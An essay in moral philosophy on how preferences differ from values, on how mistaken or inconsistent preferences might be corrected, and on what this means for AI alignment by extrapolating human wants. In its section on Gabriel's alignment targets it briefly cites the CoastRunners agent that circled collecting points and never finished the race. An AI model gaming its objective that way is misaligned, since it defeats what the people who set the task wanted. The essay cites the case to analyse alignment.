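# Values and Preferences: The Distinction in Moral Philosophy and Whether an AI Must Learn Values to Extrapolate

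## What preferences, values and extrapolation are

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee. A person's values are the things she cares about for their own sake and treats as reasons for ranking her options one way rather than another. Philosophers, economists and psychologists don't always use the words in these senses. In ordinary talk people use them interchangeably, but the difference becomes clear when people correct themselves.

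A woman prefers a flat by the park to one by the station because she thinks it is quieter. She wants quiet so that she can practise the cello, and she wants to play the cello for its own sake. Then she learns that the city will dig up the street by the park for two years, and she now prefers the station flat. She will probably say that she was wrong about the flats, but she will not say that she was wrong about the cello. Some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would have a machine make such corrections on people's behalf, acting on what they would want if they knew more instead of on what they ask for now. Anyone who makes such a proposal has to say what guides the corrections. Philosophers have long asked a version of this question about people alone, namely which of a person's wants, if any, entitle her to overrule the others.

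### Preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim "X is better than Y". It is comparative because it takes two objects, whereas a desire takes one. In the encyclopedia's entry on desire, Nora, who desires tea, typically makes herself a cup and feels the urge for one if she has to wait. Her desire doesn't rank tea against anything else, and she could also desire coffee and prefer it to tea.

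A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer infers from a person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, leaving out mental states. On the simplest rule, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. An example in the encyclopedia shows how this rule can fail. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. By the rule, she ranks taking nothing at least as high as taking the apple, and the reverse, so she is indifferent between them. In fact she likes apples but dislikes taking a host's last one. Choices also depend on beliefs, so the woman's decision to sign for the park flat does not show that she likes roadworks.

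A *stated preference* is a preference a person reports when asked. People can state preferences even between options that nobody can choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. Philosophers disagree about whether the answer is a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind or just another piece of behaviour.

An *all-things-considered preference* is a ranking that takes into account everything that matters to the person. A client comparing designs for a new building may have one ranking by cost, another by looks and another by fire safety, and must combine these into a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining such rankings can meet four plausible conditions and also always yield an order that is complete and free of circles. Some psychologists hold that people construct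 their overall rankings when asked, influenced by how the question is put, which would leave an observer no finished ranking to discover.

Even economists' use of the word "preference" is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that economists mean all-things-considered judgements, whatever they say about choice. Erik Angner replies in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics needs no explicit definition of that kind.

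### Three uses of "value"

Sometimes "value" means what is good, whether or not anyone cares about it. If friendship is valuable in this sense, a whole society could fail to notice that it is. Within this sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* distinguishes what is good simply from what is good *for* someone, which is a matter of her welfare.

"Value" can also refer to a person's attitude. If a woman values playing the cello, that is a fact about her, and it would still be true if cello music were worthless. Some philosophers think this attitude is a kind of wanting, while others think it is a belief that something is good.

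Psychologists use "values" to mean something they can measure with a questionnaire. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values is the best known in psychology, lists six features of values, including that they are beliefs tied to feeling, refer to desirable goals, apply across situations and serve as standards (Schwartz, 2022). The European Social Survey (2023) uses much the same conception, in which people who consider independence an important value become aroused when it is threatened and despair when they cannot protect it. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries, where individuals' priorities differed a good deal but most societies' average rankings were similar. Value scores resemble traits in that they vary by degree and tend to remain stable through adulthood, though Schwartz distinguishes values from traits. The scores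 are also coarse, so nobody could use a high score for independence to predict which flat the cellist will take.

Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) separates intrinsic goodness from instrumental goodness, which is goodness as a means to something else that is good. On a strict view, a thing is intrinsically good if a universe containing only that thing would be good. Wants can similarly be instrumental or final. The cellist wants quiet for what it leads to, which is an instrumental want, and wants to play for its own sake, which is a final want. But not every final want is a value. A person may crave something for its own sake and still not see the craving as a reason to do anything.

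Extrapolation is working out what a person would want if she knew more, reasoned better or had more self-control, or what she would want in a situation she has not faced. Philosophers call imagining these improvements idealisation. The most ambitious proposal to use it is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), in which an AI would act on what humanity would agree on wanting if people were improved in these ways.

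A person's preferences can change without correcting a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes changes that come from new beliefs from changes in a person's basic evaluations. The cellist changed her mind about the flats because she learned something about a street. If she had instead lost interest in music, she might have made the same change without having been mistaken before, and an observer who saw only the change could not tell which had happened.

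### Six things an AI could align with

AI researchers use *alignment* to mean the task of getting a system to act as people want, or as it should. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) asked what the system should align with. He listed six candidates, mostly for the case of one person and one machine, and found problems with each.

An agent could follow *instructions*, doing what the person tells it to do, but the result may not be what the person wanted. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an agent set to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled for ever, collecting points, and never finished the race. An agent that follows *intentions* does what the person meant, which avoids excessive literalism. But people can intend harmful things or form intentions based on bad information, and a very fast system may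 have to act before anyone has formed an intention.

The third candidate is *revealed preferences*. The agent watches what people do, infers what they want and helps them get it. But many different reward functions (which assign numerical scores to states or actions) fit the same behaviour equally well, and because emergencies are rare, ordinary behaviour reveals little about what people would want in one. Gabriel also doubts that these preferences should have the authority to guide the agent. People choose things that harm them, some want to see others fail, and people who have lived with deprivation may have learned to want less.

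With *ideal preferences*, the agent does what the person would want if she were rational and informed. This is the candidate nearest to extrapolation. In Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are the preferences someone would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, there seems to be no easy way to work out these ideal preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Gabriel objects that a person with all the facts and flawless means-end reasoning could still want to hurt herself or somebody else. This objection would apply even if we had a perfect method for working out ideal preferences.

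An agent could instead serve a person's *interests*, meaning what is objectively best for her, such as health, security and relationships. But stealing may be in her interest and still be wrong. Gabriel's final option is *values*, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. This allows the agent to consider justice, animals and people not yet born. It doesn't settle whose moral beliefs count, and Gabriel thinks we should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

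Gabriel uses "values" in a slightly different sense from the one in the cellist example. He takes the word to mean facts about what is good or bad, but grants that in practice an AI would have to align with somebody's beliefs about such facts. The cellist's love of the cello is not a moral belief, so on his list it would have to fall under her preferences or her interests.

### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

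Most papers on aligning AI with human values do not draw distinctions of this sort. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this omission in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four heavily cited papers on training AI models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Each paper went to two of the five annotators, all co-authors, who read it and answered 13 questions about it. They could answer "not applicable".

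| Question | Result | Raw agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% |
| Are values revealed preferences or prescribed principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them so | 89% |
| Does the method maximise utility (a single numerical score)? | 87% do | 84% |
| Does the paper identify whose values? | 91% do not | 80% |
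| Are values static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51% |

The last row deserves little weight, since the annotators disagreed about as often as they agreed. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the raw figures in their table average nearer 70% across all questions. The finding about preferences is among the firmer ones, though it is partly a product of the sampling. All four starting papers belong to a line of research that trains models on people's judgements of their outputs, often by asking which of two answers is better, and papers that cite them will tend to work with preferences too. So the 82% describes an influential tradition, which Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors criticised in 2024 as "preferentist", rather than everyone who thinks about alignment.

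A second review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, supports the result on definitions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched a database instead of starting from a few famous papers, analysed 172 articles and coded 85 of them in full. They found that definitions of "value alignment" were diverse and often shallow, and that some articles gave none. This is more striking because their screening favoured papers that attempt a definition, but only one person did the coding.

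The vagueness carries over into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the system learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a verdict enters this process in the same form whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Asking people to state their values does not remove the difficulty. Of 1,500 people in 75 countries who described how an AI should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some a willingness to voice unpopular views.

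### Three claims to test

The claim that preferences can be wrong but values cannot appeals to followers of David Hume. On Hume's view, as Gabriel presents it, someone could have full information, reason soundly about means, and still have any end. A preference can therefore rest on a false belief, but a final want cannot be true or false. It follows only that reason cannot show a value to be wrong, not that the value is right. People who fear paternalism may like the claim too. Immanuel Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen all held, in different ways, that rationality also applies to the choice of ends. They would say that someone who gives up friends and health to count blades of grass is making a mistake even if she has her facts right. This dispute is about what a person values. If "values" instead means facts about what is good, the claim that values cannot be wrong is trivial, because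 facts are never mistaken.

One view is that people's wants about their own wants justify siding with some of their ordinary preferences against others. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he did not has such a higher-order want, which philosophers call a second-order desire and AI researchers call a meta-preference. Harry Frankfurt made these wants central to his account of what it is to be a person, and the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses them to help settle conflicts among a person's preferences. Gary Watson objected that a want about a want is still just another want and has no special authority. He looked for that authority in what people value.

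*An algorithm that extrapolates needs values represented explicitly.* An explicit representation is a separate component that records what someone values and that people can inspect. The alternative is for this information to be spread through a model of the person's behaviour. A system with a record of every flat the cellist has viewed may be unable to infer what she would want if she moved abroad, while one that stores the fact that she plays for the love of it has some basis for doing so. Gabriel's point about rarely observed situations supports the claim, as does Armstrong's project of compiling a person's preferences into a utility function. Paul Christiano's work gives a reason to doubt it. He proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would conclude after long reflection, which would not require anyone to write down that person's values first.

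## How a preference can be mistaken

### Fred and the two boxes

In the simplest case, a preference is mistaken because it rests on one false belief. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B.

Decision theorists use a formula for the expected value of an action that keeps Fred's beliefs apart from his wants:

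U(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o), summed over all outcomes o

Here *a* is an action, such as taking box A, and *o* is an outcome, such as getting the diamond. P(o | a) is how likely Fred thinks the outcome is if he takes the action, and V(o) is how much he wants it. Yudkowsky gives no probabilities, so suppose Fred is 80% sure the diamond is in A, and let V be 1 for the diamond and 0 for an empty box.

| | U(take A) | U(take B) | Fred prefers |
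|---|---|---|---|
| Fred is 80% sure of A | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | A |
| Fred learns it is in B | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 | B |

Correcting the belief reverses the preference, although V is the same in both rows. If p is Fred's probability that the diamond is in A, the difference between the two expected values is (2p − 1) × (V(diamond) − V(empty box)). As long as he would rather have a diamond than an empty box, his preference depends only on whether p is above or below one half.

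If Fred was 80% sure the diamond was in box A, asking for A was sensible, and asking for B would have been a mistake that happened to get him the diamond. His preference for A was wrong only in that it would not get him what he wanted. Yudkowsky offers several ways to describe the problem with giving Fred box A: he would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen B, he really wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he would have asked for B had he known. Normally all of these are true at once. But if box A held a perfect glass copy, Fred might be delighted and never regret his choice, and he would still not have a diamond.

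Fred's case fits Hume's view that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief. Fred stops wanting box A once he learns where the diamond is, but his desire for the diamond doesn't depend on any belief about boxes.

V(diamond) may depend on other beliefs, though. Suppose Fred wants to sell the diamond to pay for a wedding, but the price of diamonds has collapsed. When he finds out, V(diamond) falls. To keep V fixed, we would have to describe the outcomes further, as "the wedding is paid for" and "the wedding is not paid for". So V in the formula is not automatically a list of someone's values. New facts leave V unchanged only if the outcomes are described in terms of what the person wants for its own sake.

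### Wanting something that does not exist

Fred could switch to box B, but Stuart Armstrong has worked through a harder case, in which a believer longs to sing God's praise in heaven. Armstrong is an atheist and thinks this longing involves a factual error. (A religious reader can substitute a god she does not believe in.) If there is no heaven, no action leads there, so P is zero and the longing has no effect on any calculation. The formula does not give the believer anything else to want.

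Armstrong looks for a replacement by splitting the longing into simpler wants. The believer may think it good to be humble, enjoy the ecstasy of worship, care about holiness and feel that she owes God gratitude. He finds nothing wrong with the humility or the ecstasy, but the gratitude has no recipient. If she feels it only towards God, Armstrong would delete it as an error, but if she is grateful more generally to those who made her who she is, she can direct it to her parents and teachers. Holiness is vaguer, so he would split it further into things like ritual and a sense of transcendence.

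Her longing also depends on an assumption about herself. Nobody alive could sing praise for eternity, or enjoy it for more than a few hours, so she presumably imagines that God's presence will change what she desires. That would make her sense of humour, favourite films and most of her other tastes irrelevant. She pictures herself in heaven but doesn't notice how little of herself would be left. Armstrong considers this, rather than her mistake about God, the main error in the preference.

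He treats one of his own wishes the same way. He would like a world where people spontaneously help each other with their problems, and he thinks he has been tacitly assuming that this would work as efficiently as markets do. But he still mildly wants such a world when he drops that assumption, so the wish is not wrong in his sense.

The believer could object that she wanted God, not a combination of humility, ecstasy and gratitude to her parents. Splitting her preference into those parts was supposed to correct it, but may have replaced it. Armstrong (2020), in *Go west, young man!*, accepts that this can happen, arguing that people form preferences over the concepts in their mental maps of the world, so a better map can destroy a preference. For example, many people learn as children that the sick deserve sympathy. Asked whether obese people deserve sympathy too, they might break "sick"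 into parts and conclude that it is wrong to shame someone if the shaming helps nobody. Armstrong finds that principle compelling, but it is not the one they started with. Similarly, a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1990s could know every fact about the break-up of his country and still not know where his loyalty should go.

Fred's correction was easy because "diamond" meant the same thing before and after he learned the truth. When a term's meaning doesn't stay the same, someone can learn from the facts that a preference needs replacing but still have several candidates to replace it.

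### Preferences that depend on the question

People also rank things inconsistently when they have no false belief about them. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets. One pair looked like this:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

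On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. If people's choices and prices both come from how much they want a bet, they should also put the higher price on the bet they choose.

Students often did not put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, while 144 never made the opposite reversal of choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher. They weren't indifferent between the bets. Their preferences averaged 2.94 on a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong", and these ratings were just as high when they later reversed themselves. The percentages below come from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic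 report.

| Experiment | Students | Price they named | Of safe bets chosen, long shot priced higher | Of long shots chosen, safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | lowest selling price, real play | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment was small but the most careful. Each student made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. A roulette wheel set a random counteroffer for each bet. If the counteroffer matched or beat the student's price, he sold the bet; otherwise he played it. Under this rule, his best strategy was to name what the bet was worth to him. Reversals in the predicted direction were still common. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced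 Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reported reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation is that people attend to different things in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it down, whereas someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this did not affect the prices of the two bets differently. The ratio of the possible winnings correlated 0.55 with how many students priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all with which bet students chose.

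David Grether and Charles Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Preference reversal survived, and on their measure paying people according to their decisions made it stronger, though later work has questioned that measure. According to Collins and James (2015), Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals became about as common in one direction as in the other, which looks more like noise than bias. So practice may make people's answers steadier, but it doesn't follow that the steadier answers are what they preferred all along.

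In the first experiment, the students' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected winnings. This could mean that the students really preferred the safe bets and merely overpriced the long shots. But that explanation assumes that their choices showed their real preferences and their prices were mistaken, when their choices were also skewed by the weight they gave to possible losses.

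*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a related experiment that didn't involve gambling. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with a mug or with the same amounts of cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It is hard to see why being told "this is yours" should double what a mug is worth to someone, but we can't tell from this result whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

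Nobody in the mug experiment was wrong about what was on offer, so there was no error in P to correct. V changed instead. With Fred, we could hold V fixed while we corrected his beliefs, but here there is no single V to hold fixed. The price of a mug is hardly one of anybody's values, and a student could be unsure about mugs but steady in caring about her friends. But to rank options, she has to weigh the things she cares about against each other, and the experiments with bets suggest that the weights can depend on the question asked.

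### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Some preferences look defective even though they are consistent and the person has her facts right. One kind is the *adaptive preference*, which shrinks to fit what is available. Jon Elster's standard example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. That fox may have a false belief, since the grapes might be sweet, so a purer case would be a fox who stops liking sweet grapes because he can't get any. Martha Nussbaum describes a woman at a brick kiln in India who did heavier work than the men for less pay and did not protest, because that was how things were.

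This woman could be right about everything she believes, including that complaining would get her nowhere. If so, she has no false beliefs to correct, as Fred did. In some cases it helps to ask what she would do if someone offered her equal pay. If she would take it at once, she had wanted it all along and had only given up hope. If she would turn it down because she thinks men should earn more, the adaptation has changed what she cares about.

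Elster thinks such preferences are defective because they form without the person's awareness, unlike those of someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. I think this can't be enough, because almost all tastes form that way. The cellist may love the cello only because there was one in her childhood home, and nobody would call her love of it a mistake for that reason. Nussbaum appeals instead to what a decent human life requires, whatever the person has come to want. That explains much better why the woman at the kiln seems wronged and the cellist does not. But it judges the preference by a standard outside the woman's wants, and anyone who accepts that standard already accepts that final ends can be defective.

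### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many behavioural economists hope to correct people's choices without appealing to an outside standard. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler want policies to make people better off as judged by themselves, and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This requires working out what someone would have chosen without those limitations. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from Daniel Hausman, who defends a version of the method as a way to measure welfare.

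Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a flawless reasoner with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the shell's errors would reveal the agent's preferences. But psychologists have not found such an agent, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect one.

In an example from Infante and colleagues, Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts and Joe's concerns don't settle which is better overall, better reasoning won't settle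 it either. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. If being rational required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would make no sense to say that Joe had that ranking all along.

A defender might answer that people with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps, and she loses money each time. But avoiding exploitation doesn't require a hidden ranking. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who refuses every exchange can't be exploited in this way, even though she has no consistent ranking of the goods either.

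Their other main example is a puzzle about gambling that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the first option in situation 1 and the second in situation 2. By the formula used for Fred, the value of the first option minus the value of the second is the same in both situations: 0.11 × V($500,000) − 0.10 × V($2,500,000) − 0.01 × V(nothing). No choice of V can make this difference positive in one situation and negative in the other.

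Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker have a method for using such answers when, for example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. They fit a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then remove the distortions and act on what remains. Infante and colleagues reply that people facing Allais's gambles have just read the probabilities and, if asked, would say that the 1% outcome has a 1% chance. They choose *as if* they had a false belief but don't have one, so removing the distortion can't be a correction like Fred's.

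The statistician Leonard Savage at first made the popular choices himself. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets and noticed that, in each situation, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes. When he set those tickets aside, both situations came down to whether he would trade a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to the first option in situation 2 and felt that he had corrected an error. Perhaps he had, given his commitment to the theory. But he could have revised his choice in situation 1 instead, and his choices would have been just as consistent with the theory.

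Hausman replied that the critique misdescribes his position, and Infante and colleagues, in *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, which bases purification on structural rather than procedural rationality. Roughly, structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural rationality concerns how she reasons. This removes the need for a perfect reasoner inside her head, which seems to me an improvement. But consistency alone rarely picks out one answer, since a student could consistently value the mug at $3, $5 or $7.

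Even if Infante and colleagues are right, we can still say that Fred was wrong to ask for box A. We need to know where the diamond is and that he would rather have it than an empty box, but we don't need a complete ranking of everything he might want. Infante and colleagues accept a case of this kind. They think it reasonable to say that a customer makes a mistake by picking a more expensive tariff when energy companies sell an identical product at different prices.

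Not every inconsistency hides a true preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's ranking: those she can fill in exactly one way, perhaps by learning or reflecting more, those she could fill in several ways, and those she can't fill at all. Purification works for the first kind. For the other two, Infante and colleagues suggest that economists *regularise* the data, which means tidying it to fit a model without claiming to have found what the person really wanted. The doctor with the unconscious patient may have to do this, since she must choose something, but she should not then say that she followed the patient's real preferences.

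The cellist's mistake about the flats was like Fred's. But the question of whether an extra hour of quiet each day is worth another hundred dollars a month in rent may have no answer until she decides, since she cares about both the music and the money.

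## What valuing something adds to wanting it

A smoker may want his next cigarette more urgently than the cellist ever wants to play. Yet he may not think the cigarette is worth having, while she would say that playing makes her life better. Some philosophers conclude that valuing is a different attitude from wanting. Others, along with some AI researchers, think that a person's values are some of her preferences, or that her preferences already include them. The craving and the lifelong commitment are useful for comparing these views, as is a whim, such as fancying strawberry ice cream today instead of vanilla.

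### Watson's two systems

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson argued that "what he most wants" can mean either what someone desires most strongly or what he most values. Watson drew this distinction in response to a puzzle about freedom. If people are free when they can do what they want, a kleptomaniac who steals on purpose seems free. He gets what he desires most strongly, but that same desire keeps him from what he most values.

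Watson therefore describes two systems in each person. The *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs and estimates of probability, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. The *motivational system* is whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a great deal, because valuing something is partly wanting it. If a supposed value never moved someone, Watson would take that as evidence that she did not hold it.

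On Watson's reading of Hume, reason can estimate the probabilities in the formula used for Fred and his boxes, but it can't set V, which is how much Fred wants each outcome. On the view Watson takes from Plato, Fred sets V by judging what is good, and that judgement itself motivates him. Appetites and passions also motivate people, so someone can act against her own V.

Wanting something can differ from valuing it in two ways. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he gives the injury no positive value, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person values what she desires but desires it more strongly than its value to her warrants.

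The difference can be hard to see from outside, as Watson shows with two men who abstain from sex. One sees some value in sex but more in celibacy, so he believes he is giving something up. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and believes he loses nothing by resisting them. Watson grants that even a desire like the second man's can give someone a reason to act, since frustration is unpleasant. But it is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower would do that as well as sex would. The smoker and the cellist differ in the same way. He might be just as happy with a pill that ended his craving, but she would not think a pill that ended her love of music gave her what she wanted.

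A list of what people want does not show which of those things they value. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant, and she wants the same thing in each case. Moral language is not a reliable sign of what someone values either. A woman brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may say so and feel guilty at the thought of it, yet see no justification for staying in her marriage. Watson would say that she has an aversion to divorce but does not value staying married. A questionnaire about values could easily record her aversion as a value.

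Watson also doesn't think that values and appetites are inherently opposed. Most people value dinner partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if tasteless capsules did away with hunger. Someone might value a cigarette after a good meal in the same way, and then their desire for it would be more than a craving. The whim for strawberry counts for a little if the person thinks small pleasures are worth having.

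For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. She must be calm because a craving can affect judgement while it lasts. A smoker, for example, may sincerely think a cigarette is worthwhile until he has finished it. Watson admits that it is something of a fiction to say most people have a worked-out conception of a good life, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims they are willing to defend.

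Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Watson owes us reasons for holding our values and for ranking them above our desires. Without such reasons, she argues, he has only moved the problem from desires to values. Watson would probably reply that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she needs some of them to criticise the rest. This explains well why a person's values represent *her* point of view, but it gives no assurance that her point of view is correct.

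### Taylor on worthy and base wants

In *What Is Human Agency?* (1985), Charles Taylor starts from Frankfurt's second-order desires and distinguishes two ways people evaluate what they want. In *weak evaluation*, a person asks which desire is more convenient to satisfy, or how to satisfy several together. In *strong evaluation*, she classifies her desires by their worth, as noble or base, profound or superficial.

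*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) illustrates this with a day at the beach. Someone who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry can do so just because she feels like it. If she then sees a child drowning, she puts down the ice cream because she thinks saving a life is worthier than enjoying a dessert, and she would not want to be a person who preferred the dessert. She can also drop her preference for vanilla the next day, but if she stopped caring whether people drown, she could not dismiss that as a change of taste, and other people would find her frightening.

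The whim for strawberry is a plain case of weak evaluation. A craving can be evaluated weakly or strongly. A smoker who minds only the cost of cigarettes is weighing one desire against others, while one who is ashamed of being ruled by nicotine is judging the craving to be base. A want does not become a value in Taylor's sense just by lasting a long time, so even the cellist's commitment might not be one. If she lost interest in music after forty years and was merely surprised, then on Taylor's account playing was a lasting taste. If she felt that she had become shallower, she had valued it strongly.

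Taylor later made strong evaluation more demanding. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), it involves standards whose validity does not depend on anyone's desires or choices. This shifts the subject from what a person values towards what is good whether or not anyone cares about it. Taylor's opponents, whom he calls naturalists, reply that experiencing something as a demand does not prove that there is one. He answers that people cannot make sense of their lives, or decide what to do, without treating some ends as worthier than others. Even if he is right, that shows only how people have to think, and they could all be mistaken. But the attitude is enough for describing what someone values, as when the woman at the beach *takes* the child's life to matter whatever she happens to want.

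### Scheffler on the emotions in valuing

It is possible to judge that something is worthwhile and not care about it much. The cellist may agree that bird-watching is a fine way to spend one's life and have no interest in birds. Samuel Scheffler asks what it is to value something, as opposed to wanting it or wanting to want it, and his answer is that valuing is a complex of several attitudes. On his account, someone who values a thing for its own sake:

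- believes that it is good or worthy
- is liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it
- regards those emotions as appropriate
- tends to treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do

Emotions explain the difference between the cellist's attitudes to music and to birds. She would be distressed if she injured her hand, and she would think the distress fitting. If the local bird reserve closed, she might agree that this was a pity but feel nothing. People can believe that any number of things are good, but they have the time and emotional capacity to value only a few.

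The smoker has strong emotions about cigarettes too, and may panic when the packet is empty. But he doesn't regard the panic as a fitting response to losing something good, so he doesn't value smoking in Scheffler's sense. The person with the whim will feel little if the shop has run out of strawberry.

One could object that the first condition is too strict. A man may keep a shabby toy from his childhood, take it with him whenever he moves house and grieve if he loses it, while insisting that it is worthless. He seems to value the toy without believing it valuable. Scheffler could answer that the man does believe it valuable, because of its history, or that he is attached to it without quite valuing it. The first answer makes the condition very easy to meet, and the second makes the disagreement largely about what "value" means. To predict what the man would rescue from a fire, it would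 help more to know his emotions and his reasons than his opinion of the toy's worth.

### The case for calling values preferences

Daniel Hausman can accept most of these observations and still deny that values compete with preferences. He understands an all-things-considered preference as a *total comparative evaluation*, so it already includes the person's values. In everyday speech, a woman might say that she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to visit a friend. Hausman counts the promise as part of what determines her preference. If she ranks the visit higher after considering everything, she prefers the visit, and no value is left outside that preference to override it.

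This view accounts well for the smoker. Neither Hausman nor Stuart Armstrong equates preference with choice, so both can say that a man who smokes against his own judgement acts against his preference. The view can also account for the drowning child. If someone would not trade a life for any amount of ice cream, her ranking puts every option in which she saves the child above every option in which she doesn't.

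Watson is closer to Hausman than a contrast between "values" and "preferences" would suggest. When he distinguishes what a person desires most strongly from what she most values, he associates the word "preference" with valuing. The all-things-considered judgements that his valuational system produces look very much like Hausman's preferences. But Hausman uses "preference" for the final ranking, while Watson uses "values" for the considerations that lead to it.

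Armstrong goes further and defines human values as preferences. He thinks this is much clearer, and he wants something definite enough to give an AI as a goal. He can still use people's meta-preferences to distinguish the preferences they call their values. The smoker's craving is a preference he would like to be rid of, the whim is one with no further wants about it, and the cellist's love of music is one she wants to keep. This account doesn't require a second kind of attitude. David Lewis also explained valuing as a kind of wanting, a desire to desire.

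The best argument for this approach is that a value must affect how a person ranks at least some options. If someone claims to value honesty but would never rank an option higher because it is honest, we doubt the claim, as Watson would. And if each of her values affects some of her rankings, a complete set of rankings would seem to leave out nothing of practical importance.

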